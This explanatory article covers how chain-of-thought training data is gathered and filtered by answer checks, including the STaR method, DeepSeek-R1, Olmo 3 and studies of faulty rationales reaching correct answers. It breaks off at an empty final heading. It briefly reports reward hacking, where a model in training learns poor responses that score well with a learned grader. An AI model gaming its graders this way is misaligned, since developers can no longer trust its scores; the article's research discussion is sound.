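# Collecting chain-of-thought training data for tasks without automatic correctness checks

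## What is chain-of-thought training data, and when can it be checked automatically?

Chain-of-thought training data consists of worked examples for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each example contains a question, written reasoning and an answer. A model trained on enough of these examples learns to write out its own reasoning before it answers, which tends to make its answers to hard questions more accurate. This reasoning, the text that comes before an answer and is supposed to lead to it, has several names in the literature, including "chain of thought", "reasoning trace" and *rationale*.

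| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | A train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes. When does it arrive? |
| Rationale | Two hours after 14:50 is 16:50. Ten more minutes make 17:00, which leaves 15 of the 25 minutes. |
| Answer | 17:15 |

Real rationales are much longer and often include false starts and revisions. Responses in the last stage of training for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, averaged more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025).

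In mathematics and programming, software can check the final answer in a chain-of-thought example, so developers can discard examples with wrong answers. Most other tasks people give language models have no such automatic check.

### How models learn from rationales

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce given texts. The training algorithm makes each token of the rationale and answer more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. In symbols, it minimises the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the rationale and answer. The loss is computed the same way for true and false steps, so the model learns to reproduce both. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning used about 2.27 million examples, roughly two thirds of them mathematics and code.

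Writing 2.27 million rationales by hand is impractical, so developers usually turn to distillation, in which a student model trains on rationales written by a teacher model. Olmo 3's teachers included two earlier reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) also distilled its model of the same name into several smaller models, which then reasoned better than their original versions. A model can also be its own teacher if it trains on a selection of its own output. But imitating a strong model doesn't always help. Further fine-tuning on rationales from Qwen3 32B made Olmo 3 worse.

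Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires no ready-made rationales, only questions and a way to mark answers. The model writes its own rationales by trial and error. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, the procedure ran as follows:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at a question, each with a rationale and a final answer between set markers.
2. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer, meaning the answer that the trainers take as correct, or runs the attempt against tests if the task is to write code. A correct attempt earns a reward. (DeepSeek-AI also rewarded correct formatting.)
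3. The algorithm gives each attempt an "advantage", its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek-AI repeated this over thousands of questions, which raised the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did not constrain the content of the reasoning.

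### Three classes of task

The method depends on having a program that checks whether an answer is correct without human judgement. For a sum, the program compares two numbers, and for a programming exercise that comes with tests, it runs the tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal logic, games with a winner, and factual questions whose answers can be checked against a database.

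These checks can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. A rule that matches answers can reject a correct one because it uses different units or wording, as *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) points out for mathematics, and wrong code can pass weak tests. The tests themselves may also be unreliable. For part of Olmo 3's programming data, a model wrote both the solution and the tests. The developers kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of its tests, then deleted the tests it failed.

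An automatic check may also cover only a small part of the task. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) gives the example of a request for a three-paragraph essay about machine learning. A program can count the paragraphs but can't judge the essay's content.

Some questions have a reference answer, but someone still has to read each response and judge whether it agrees with that answer. For example, a chemistry textbook might ask why a dark blue solution forms when you add ammonia to copper sulphate. The textbook's answer runs through several reactions and ends with copper and ammonia joined in a new ion. A student could give the same explanation in other words, in another order and with one equation fewer, and still be right, but exact matching would mark it wrong. Searching for the name of the ion would accept an answer from someone who had memorised the name but got the chemistry wrong.

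Such questions are common even in mathematics. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, analysed real exam questions and found that only 60.3% of the mathematical ones had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. Across many subjects, the share was 45.4%. Mathematics answers seem easy to check largely because of which problems researchers choose. Reference answers average about one word in the two standard research collections, GSM8K and MATH, but between 34 and 54 words, depending on the level, in the paper's school mathematics data.

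Many requests have no reference answer. If someone asks how to reply to a hurtful letter from a brother, one adviser might suggest a short, warm note and another a month's silence, and both could be giving good advice. It is hard to see who could write an answer key for such a request. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a "verification gap" in open-ended tasks, which developers increasingly try to fill with rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge marks as met or not met.

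All three classes appear in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. A matching program checks mathematical answers, and tests check code. For chat questions with a reference answer, a model judge (a language model that grades responses) compares the response with the reference and returns a score between 0 and 1. When there is no reference, the judge scores the response without a comparison. General chat made up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts.

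Developers have reason to prefer the program, because a model in training can learn to write poor responses that score well with a learned grader, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI used rewards from learned preference models only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's last training stage, because more steps seemed to lead to reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make a task checkable by program if they can. This is sound advice for choosing training tasks, but it does little to help the person with the letter.

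### What a check certifies

Even a perfect automatic check verifies only the answer, not the rationale. In the train example, a model might write, "Two hours after 14:50 is 16:40, and 35 more minutes make 17:15." Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel and the answer matches, so the example enters the training set on the same terms as the correct one. A *faulty pass* is a rationale like this, which contains a serious error but still ends in the correct answer.

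Reinforcement learning has the same problem because its objective reinforces any rationale that yields a correct answer, as *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. Su and colleagues explain that researchers count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct because reliably assessing individual steps remains an open challenge.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often correct answers come with faulty reasoning. Three leading models attempted 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, and physicists and language models then searched the solutions for false steps. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained at least one false step. Most of these errors did little damage, because the model corrected them or abandoned that approach, the false claim was a side remark, or a calculation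 slip didn't change the result. Only two solutions rested on a bad argument. One answered a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model argued about an amplitude instead, and its answer was correct because both go down.

That result is fairly reassuring for strong models on physics, but the count is rough. When human and machine reviewers checked the same solution, they agreed on whether it contained an error only 79% of the time. The reference answers are more concerning, because checking against a wrong answer rewards the model for repeating the mistake. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 of the benchmark's questions and judged 16 of the supplied answers incorrect or physically defective.

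A rationale can also be harmless but have little effect on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with verifiable rewards on 40 puzzle-like tasks. To test whether the model relied on its rationale, they cut the rationale off at successive points and recorded how much the probability of the final answer changed. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the rationale as training went on. They also gave the rationale to a second model, with and without the question, to see whether it led to the same answer each time. On 17 tasks, it did so less often after training than before. Accuracy still generally rose. On tasks where it rose by more than 50 points, both measures reliably improved, presumably because the model could not learn those tasks without real reasoning.

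Formal proof is the one clear case in which a program verifies the argument, and few subjects allow anything similar. In a language such as Lean or Isabelle, the proof is the answer, and the software checks every step of it, but not any reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

Outside mathematics and code, even the final answer usually can't be checked automatically. If a model explains the blue solution incorrectly, no program will detect the error, and a developer who keeps the example has no guarantee that either the conclusion or the steps are correct.

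### Checkable data is narrow, and it runs out

One might reply that developers should simply train on what they can check and hope that the skill carries over. Up to a point they do. But the supply is lopsided. NVIDIA's training set of 136,000 checkable problems is a good example, since its makers wanted variety:

| Kind of problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 |
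| Science and related subjects | 25,000 |
| Code | 24,000 |
| Following precise instructions | 10,000 |

NVIDIA started with 274,000 science problems. It removed those without a retrievable solution, then used a model to check whether DeepSeek-R1's responses agreed with the source solutions, and dropped the problems where they didn't. About 9% of the original collection remained. This procedure removes garbled questions, but it must also remove sound ones that DeepSeek-R1 could not solve, which are arguably the ones most worth keeping.

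Other teams also discard questions that are hard to check automatically. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK*, aimed to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics, but dropped every open-ended question with a reference answer longer than ten words because a rule could not mark it reliably. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, observe that developers typically discard theorem proving and medical diagnosis for the same reason. They also examined a collection of 1,656,000 machine-written programming problems, of which only 380,000 had tests.

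The remaining problems become less useful as training continues because of how the advantage is calculated. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 16 fail. As the model improves, it succeeds on every attempt at more of the easier problems and stops learning from them.

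Lu and colleagues studied a model of 1.5 billion parameters that had already trained on the NVIDIA set for more than 20,000 GPU-hours. Only about a quarter of the 136,000 problems still produced both successes and failures. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on the same data improved the model's scores by 0.63 percentage points in mathematics, 0.95 in code and 0.13 in science. The performance of a stronger model of 4 billion parameters levelled off or declined after about 300 training steps, whereas an earlier small model had kept improving for more than 2,000.

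The figure of one quarter comes from one small model and one data set, and other evidence is less discouraging. The Allen Institute extended the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 750 steps to 2,300 by training on the same data again. Scores on the 2025 AIME rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, and the developers stopped because they lacked computing power, with performance "not yet fully saturated". Training can also stall while the problems are still useful. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) traces plateaus both to prompts that were too easy or effectively impossible and to faults in the checks or the data that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

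Some problems that a model already solves every time can still be used for training. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems that a model had solved in eight attempts out of eight and asked the model to write deliberately wrong solutions as well. Adding these failures to the group made the advantages nonzero again. Average scores over eight benchmarks were 6.4% to 9.0% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary training on the same problems.

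This kind of recycling extends the supply of mathematics problems but produces none in medicine or law. Lu and colleagues made new problems by turning previously discarded texts into multiple-choice questions, then used them to train a small model that had nearly stopped improving on its old training set. The largest gain was 3.48 percentage points in science, where checkable data had been scarcest, compared with 0.13 from more training on the old set.

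## Who writes the rationales, and how does an answer filter select them?

Turning discarded texts into multiple-choice questions gives developers a question and an answer, but supervised fine-tuning also needs a rationale, the reasoning that connects them. People wrote the rationales at first. Stronger models now write most of them, and a model can also write its own training examples. When a model writes the rationales, developers usually apply an *answer filter*, which keeps a rationale only if its final answer matches the reference answer.

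### Human writers

*Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017) introduced an early large collection of 100,000 algebra word problems, each with an answer and a rationale in words and formulas. The hope was that a model would learn a series of small steps more easily than a jump from question to answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) criticized the collection's repetitive templates and poor quality control of solutions, and noted that even a corrected subset had inconsistencies in around 30% of its data.

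Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI therefore hired people to write GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Freelancers from Upwork wrote the first thousand, and the data-labelling company Surge AI helped to produce the rest. Other workers then solved every problem again. If their answer differed from the original, the team fixed or dropped the problem. A second round of checks on a smaller subset still found disagreements on 1.7% of the problems.

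In this answer filter, people write the solutions and other people solve the problems again to check the final answers. It works because the answers are numbers. It doesn't check the written solutions, and Cobbe and colleagues allow that more than 1.7% of the problems may contain subtle errors. Still, a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems after fine-tuning on the solutions, but only 5.2% after fine-tuning on the final answers alone.

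Outside mathematics, researchers often took questions that already had answers and asked people to explain them. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) did this in *e-SNLI* for about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One pair, labeled "contradiction", describes an adult holding a stick and an adult walking away empty-handed. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, explained, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

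A program can catch some bad explanations, but no program can tell whether an explanation is good. The web form rejected explanations of fewer than three words and copies of the original sentences. The researchers also searched for stock phrases and sent 11% of the explanations back for rewriting. They then graded a random sample of 1,000 by hand and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was 19.55% for pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, partly because workers had an incentive to keep explanations short and often gave one reason where several were necessary. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a later thesis on the same data, reports that the 6,325 workers wrote an average of 86 explanations each, with a standard deviation of 403, so a small group must have written a great many.

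In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Again, the workers saw the correct choice before they wrote. Many explanations were still noisy after automatic checks. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) later found the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" more than 400 times in the newer version of the data.

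The two projects had different results, and it is not obvious that data like this helps. Camburu and colleagues' model labelled 83.96% of the test pairs correctly when it also learned to write explanations, and 84.01% when it didn't. Rajani and colleagues trained one model to write explanations like the workers' and gave its output to a second model, which chose the answer. The second model's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.6%.

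The price of a human explanation depends mostly on how long it takes to write. *COPA-SSE* (2022), a set of short commonsense explanations, paid workers $0.30 per explanation, then $0.40 in a second round limited to workers with good ratings. The whole project cost $8,651.16. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) paid $2.00 per question for seven to ten minutes of writing, plus $0.30 per rationale for a one-minute check. At $2.00 per example, a set as large as Olmo 3's 2.27 million fine-tuning examples would cost about $4.5 million. Both projects recruited on Mechanical Turk, and doctors or lawyers would presumably charge much more.

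*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) extends the argument to all language model training text. It argues that fair pay for the writers would be the largest cost of building a model, even at minimum wages and the shortest feasible writing time. Developers have mostly avoided this cost by taking text from the web without paying for it.

People hired to write training data may use AI to do it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, which hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, confirmed that it removes anyone it catches doing so. Reviewers who check for AI use aren't allowed to use detection software, which is described as unreliable in their instructions. They look instead for repeated words, telltale punctuation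 and suspiciously fast work.

Cox relied on internal documents and a handful of anonymous contractors, so we don't know how common the practice is. The work he describes is mainly rating and criticising ChatGPT's responses, but writing a rationale takes longer than rating and must be at least as tempting to delegate. Delegation would matter less for problems like those in GSM8K, because a second worker can find a wrong answer whoever produced it. When the answer is a matter of judgement, the buyer can check little besides the style.

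DeepSeek-AI raises a different objection to human rationales in *DeepSeek-R1*. It argues that people's written solutions often omit the points where the writer checks or reconsiders a step, and that a model that imitates people can't discover methods better than theirs. The concern about omissions is reasonable for textbook solutions, although one could also pay people to write down their false starts.

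### Teacher models

By 2023, researchers were using models to write rationales on a scale that few could afford with human writers. Microsoft trained Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, on explanations from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The CoT Collection, also from 2023, contained 1.84 million machine-written rationales for 1,060 tasks.

DeepSeek-AI began training R1 on a much smaller set of a few thousand examples. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its rationales were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek-AI had R1-Zero write several rationales for each prompt, then used programs to discard those with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some rationales in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more, using these as examples, and people checked the results.

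R1's first-person reasoning style ("Hmm, okay, let me break this down") is thus partly a product decision. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges this and warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Fine-tuning on these few thousand examples raised the base model's score on the 2024 AIME to 59.0%, achieving about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made through reinforcement learning.

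After a round of reinforcement learning, the improved model wrote most of a second, much larger set of about 800,000 examples. For the roughly 600,000 reasoning problems among them, DeepSeek-AI used *rejection sampling*, in which the model answered each question several times and the company kept only the correct responses.

If a teacher answers a question correctly with probability p, rejection sampling takes 1/p attempts on average to produce one usable rationale. That is two attempts when p = 0.5 and a hundred when p = 0.01. The rationales that pass the filter are a fair sample of what the teacher writes when its answer is right, including any that reach the answer through faulty reasoning. Unless the developers limit the number per question, easy questions supply far more examples than hard ones.

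In its first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI had used only questions that a program could mark, which excluded mathematical proofs. For the larger set, it also included questions whose responses a program couldn't compare with the reference answer, and used DeepSeek-V3, its general chat model, to label those responses "correct" or "incorrect". The model's instructions define a correct response as one whose reasoning and conclusion both agree with the reference, but it can hardly compare the reasoning if the reference is only a final answer. DeepSeek-AI also removed rationales with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which selects for readability rather than sound reasoning.

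The remaining 200,000 or so examples covered writing, translation, factual questions and other general requests. DeepSeek-AI reused part of DeepSeek-V3's training data for these. For some tasks it also prompted V3 to write a rationale before answering, though not for simple messages such as "hello". Human annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy.

What they could check varies widely. One of the company's examples is a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The rationale covers octopuses and squid, the idea of a treasure hunt, and a plan to write four-line stanzas and save the twist for the end. A reader can easily confirm that the poem ends with the right words, but it is hard to say what would make the rationale incorrect, unless the poem doesn't follow the plan.

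| Subject | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| General requests | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| Science and related subjects | 10,124 | 4,929 |

Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the examples and, because their rationales are so long, about 92% of the tokens. General requests make up 22% of the examples and 6% of the tokens. So although the set deliberately included tasks without an automatic check, the model learned to imitate mostly reasoning about mathematics and code.

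It's also unclear how much the general examples contributed, because the 800,000 training examples also included new programming and reasoning data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model judges chat responses, the score rose from 55.8 to 62.1 after training on the full set. The final stage of reinforcement learning, which used learned preference models as well as automatic checks, raised it further, to 87.6.

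The economic case is much clearer. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek-AI values at $10,000, or a little over one cent per example. One human-written reading-comprehension question cost $2.00, enough to generate about 160 of these examples, most of them far longer. The $10,000 excludes annotators' wages and the cost of training the teacher models. Training R1-Zero alone took $202,000 of GPU time, but a developer who downloads a trained teacher avoids that cost.

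### A model that trains on its own rationales

Someone has to build the first good teacher, and for a model at the frontier there may be no stronger one to copy. Zelikman and colleagues, at Stanford University and Google Research, showed in 2022 that a model could start from a handful of worked examples and write the rest of its training set itself. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner or STaR, requires many questions with known answers but almost no rationales. The main loop runs as follows:

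1. Write a prompt with a few worked examples, typically about ten, each with a question, a rationale and an answer.
2. Add each training question to the prompt in turn, and let the model write a rationale and an answer.
3. Keep the rationales whose answers match the reference answers, and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the rationales from step 3.
5. Return to step 2 with the newly trained model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

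In step 4, each round starts from the original model rather than the latest one to avoid overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new questions. The latest model therefore only produces training data for the next one. The complete method adds a step in which the model is given the correct answer to each question it missed and writes a rationale for that answer.

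STaR looks like ordinary fine-tuning with a filter, but Zelikman and colleagues show that it approximates a simple form of reinforcement learning. Let x be a question, y its reference answer, and r̂ and ŷ the rationale and answer that the model writes. The indicator 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The objective is the expected number of correct answers over the whole training set:

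J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y)]

To improve the model, the training algorithm needs the gradient of J, which gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. The expectation for one question is a sum over every possible rationale and answer, each weighted by its probability p(r̂, ŷ | x). Only these probabilities depend on the parameters. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient is again an expectation, which one can estimate from samples:

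∇J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y) · ∇log p(r̂, ŷ | x)]

Suppose the model attempts a question four times and only the second attempt is correct. The indicator multiplies the terms for the other three attempts by zero, leaving only the gradient of the log-probability of the second attempt. Supervised fine-tuning on that attempt follows the same gradient, so discarding the wrong attempts before fine-tuning only drops terms that are already zero.

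The match is only approximate. STaR makes one attempt per question, always choosing the most probable next token, whereas a proper estimate would use random samples. It also trains for many steps on each batch of rationales before writing new ones. Both choices save computation, but the first may bias which rationales the model explores. STaR also ignores wrong attempts, whereas R1-Zero's training made them less probable.

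As in R1-Zero's training, the objective does not include the quality of the rationale. Zelikman and colleagues assume, plausibly, that rationales with correct answers are better on average than those with incorrect ones, and they present not having to check the reasoning as an advantage.

They tested the method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On the addition of numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on answers without rationales. The other two tests used questions in ordinary language:

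| Version of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR, main loop | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR, complete method | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The 72.5% score attracted attention because a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger had scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. These models are now outdated, but the relative gain is still informative. On CommonsenseQA, the main loop beat fine-tuning on answers by 8.8 percentage points, although it used only 69.7% of the training questions.

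The ten human-written examples also mattered more than would be expected from so few. Without them in the prompts during fine-tuning, the main loop's accuracy was 60.9%, barely higher than that from training on answers.

Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 online workers to rank rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly. The workers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to the human ones from Rajani and colleagues' collection. The human rationales were easy to beat, since the collection includes 400 copies of the sentence about rivers, and Zelikman and colleagues avoid claiming that the model reasoned as well as people.

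On GSM8K, good human rationales still had a large advantage. Cobbe and colleagues' model of the same size solved 20.6% of the problems after training on the paid workers' solutions, about twice STaR's score. The two teams used different base models, but these scored about the same when trained on answers alone, at 5.2% and 5.8%. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the workers had solved every training problem, while the main loop had usable rationales for only a quarter of them.

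### What the loop needs, and where it stalls

STaR replaces human rationales but still needs a human reference answer for every training question, and a program must be able to tell whether the model's answer matches it. CommonsenseQA meets these conditions because its questions are multiple-choice, so the program only has to compare letters. The indicator in the objective is undefined for a request without a reference answer, such as the one about the brother's letter.

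The model must also start out better than chance. A simple calculation explains why. Suppose the model reasons soundly on a share k of the questions and always gets those right, and on the others it guesses, with a probability c of being right. The share of sound rationales among those that pass the filter is then

k / (k + c(1 − k))

If k is 20% and the answer is a number that nobody could guess, c is close to zero and nearly every surviving rationale is sound. With the same k and five answer options, c is 20%, and the share of surviving rationales that are sound falls to 56%. The model's overall accuracy would then be 36%, close to GPT-J's starting point on CommonsenseQA. With two options, only a third of the surviving rationales are sound. If k is zero, the filter keeps only lucky guesses, however many questions there are.

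Real models don't divide neatly into reasoning and guessing, but the results of Zelikman and colleagues fit the pattern. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition. They also warn that many poor rationales pass the filter on yes-or-no questions, a problem they leave unsolved.

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, applied the answer filter to judgments of quality, which are closer to the letter from the brother than to anything in mathematics. Their model read a request and two responses, reasoned about them and chose the better one. The filter kept the rationales whose choice matched the preference recorded in the data. Fine-tuning the model on these rationales did not improve its agreement with the recorded preferences, which was 67.75% before training and 67.4% after.

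A different training method, which also used the rationales that had led to wrong choices and taught the model to prefer the correct ones, reached 73.9%. So the recorded preferences did contain something to learn that the model didn't learn from the filtered rationales. One possible reason is that half of all careless guesses pass the filter when there are only two options, as calculated above. Another is that the model learned little from imitating what it already wrote most of the time. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The improvement on this data also didn't require reasoning, because models trained on the preferences without any rationales scored about the same, 73% to 74%.

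Even when both conditions hold, the loop eventually stops improving. A question that the model gets wrong contributes nothing to the gradient, so the model can learn to solve it only through practice on other questions. This sometimes works very well. In the addition experiment, the model in the main loop was generally poor at adding numbers of a given length until it had become good at numbers one digit shorter. Addition suits this kind of learning because its problems run from easy to hard and all use the same procedure, which is seldom true of questions about medicine or law.

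Once a round solves no new questions, the next training set is much the same as the last, and progress stops. On GSM8K, the main loop ran for 36 rounds, and three quarters of the training questions still contributed no rationale.

Zelikman and colleagues found that letting the model try each question more often and with more randomness made matters worse. More attempts do produce more correct answers, since a question with a 5% chance of success yields at least one in ten attempts about 40% of the time. But the extra correct answers more often came with incorrect reasoning, and the written steps degenerated into nonsense as the model trained on them. DeepSeek-AI later sampled several attempts per question with even more randomness and obtained excellent training data, presumably because R1-Zero was a far stronger model and seldom reached correct answers by luck.

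A stronger teacher can solve some of the questions the student can't, but not all of them. Zelikman and colleagues instead showed the model the correct answer and asked for a rationale that led to it. In the final round on CommonsenseQA, this produced rationales for another 8.5% of the training questions, compared with only 0.5% on GSM8K.

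## How many faulty rationales pass an answer check?

The calculation for a model that either reasons or guesses can be extended to every kind of faulty pass. Let p be the chance that a rationale is sound when the model writes one for a given question, and g the chance that a faulty rationale still ends in the correct answer, whether because the model guessed, remembered the answer, skipped a step or made errors that cancelled out. If sound rationales always end correctly, a share p of all attempts passes the filter on merit and a further share (1 − p)g passes despite an error. The share of sound rationales among those the developer keeps is therefore

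p / (p + (1 − p)g)

Suppose that 40 of every 100 rationales are sound, so p = 0.4:

| Kind of answer | g | Rationales kept, out of 100 | Faulty ones among them | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 0.02 | 41.2 | 1.2 | 3% |
| Five options | 0.2 | 52 | 12 | 23% |
| Yes or no | 0.5 | 70 | 30 | 43% |

A developer sees only how many rationales the filter keeps, so yes-or-no questions look the most productive. The faulty shares rise quickly with a weaker model. At p = 0.1, the three shares are 15%, 64% and 82%.

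### More attempts, more faulty passes

Developers often let a model try a hard question several times. If the model can't reason soundly about the question, every rationale that passes is faulty, and extra attempts make it more likely that one will pass. With five options and g = 0.2, one attempt passes 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight attempts passes is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%.

The share of faulty rationales in a training set depends on what the developer keeps. Suppose there are 100 five-option questions, and the model reasons soundly 80% of the time on half of them and never on the other half, so p again averages 0.4. With one attempt per question, the filter keeps about 52 rationales, of which 12 are faulty. If the developer allows eight attempts and keeps one rationale with a correct answer per question, the set grows to about 92, of which 44 are faulty. The faulty share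 rises from 23% to 48% because most of the new examples come from questions the model can't solve. Keeping every rationale with a correct answer would hold the share at 23%, but four fifths of the set would then come from the questions the model can usually solve.

These figures assume that the reference answer is right, that the filter recognises it, that attempts are independent and that g is the same for every faulty attempt. None of these assumptions is quite true. If a model makes the same mistake in all eight attempts, it will give the same answer each time, which brings the 83% back towards 20%. Errors also don't spread evenly over the options. Zelikman and colleagues point out that on CommonsenseQA, simple tricks such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question succeed about 30% of the time without any reasoning. With g = 0.3, the faulty share in the first example rises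 from 23% to 31%. A tempting wrong option would lower g, and with it the faulty share.

In Zelikman and colleagues' STaR experiments, a mistake in the working of an addition problem almost always produced a wrong sum. On CommonsenseQA, however, some of the rationales that passed the answer check merely asserted that the chosen option had the property the question asked about. A faulty rationale is even more likely to reach the right answer by luck when there are only two options, which is why they warn about yes-or-no questions.

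### What human reviewers found

Answer checks should work well for mathematics with free-form answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this by having people review solutions step by step. They used six open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and gave them 100 problems from MATH, 90 from AIME and 100 from an olympiad collection. A model wrote up to 256 solutions to each problem, and a learned scorer picked one. Reviewers marked a solution with a correct answer as faulty if it skipped an essential step, made a logical or calculation error, or misunderstood a concept. They were allowed to ignore slips that didn't affect the answer. The resulting dataset contains 453 labelled solutions.

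Faulty rationales passed the answer check in every model and data set, and were more common on harder problems. General-purpose Llama models produced more of them on AIME than the specialised Qwen models. Even the smallest Qwen model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, mainly because the Llama model skipped steps and made more logical errors. In one solution, the Llama model wrote seven steps with headings, described calculations in most of them without doing them, and then gave the correct answer, 245.

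The review also supports the calculation about repeated attempts. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts has the correct answer. Under automatic marking, pass@N was far higher than the score for the single solution the scorer picked. After human review the two were much closer, so many of the extra problems that repeated sampling seemed to solve had only faulty solutions.

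Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give more detail on the types of error. They collected 680 solutions, four for each of 170 competition problems, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had trained with rewards for correct answers alone. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of the ways in which bad reasoning reached correct answers. Four doctoral students then judged the solutions and revised the list. Their final breakdown covers 131 cases:

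| Type of fault | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Finding a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, when the question asks for numerator plus denominator (29 either way) |
| Overgeneralisation | 21 | Testing a rule for n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting it for every n |
| "Miracle step" | 21 | Writing down the correct value after confused working that doesn't lead to it |
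| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the largest area |
| Irrelevant error | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value |

In the study's comparison of human and machine judgments, people marked 152 (38%) of this model's 403 solutions with correct answers as faulty. For this model and a second one with different training combined, the share marked faulty was 14% on MATH, 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC (another American competition) and 53% on an olympiad collection.

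The 38% rate includes gaps in rigour that many teachers would let pass, such as forgetting to check that x isn't zero in a problem where it can't be. The physicists who worked with Yeadon and colleagues distinguished such gaps from bad arguments and found that very few solutions rested on one of the latter, though the models they tested were much stronger.

The miracle steps are harder to excuse. Mang and colleagues asked the model for an answer with no reasoning and checked its 64 most likely replies. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. They suspect the model had memorised many of the answers, though they acknowledge the evidence is only correlational. If they are right, g can be high for a free-form question simply because the question is well known.

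Stronger models also reached correct answers through faulty reasoning in 2025. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which all of the small model's correct answers had come from faulty reasoning, and gave them to four leading models. The reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct solutions and in 12 of the 25 from o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. These rates are higher than usual because of how the questions were chosen, and o4-mini's solutions were so terse that reviewers could not always follow them.

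### Audits by language models

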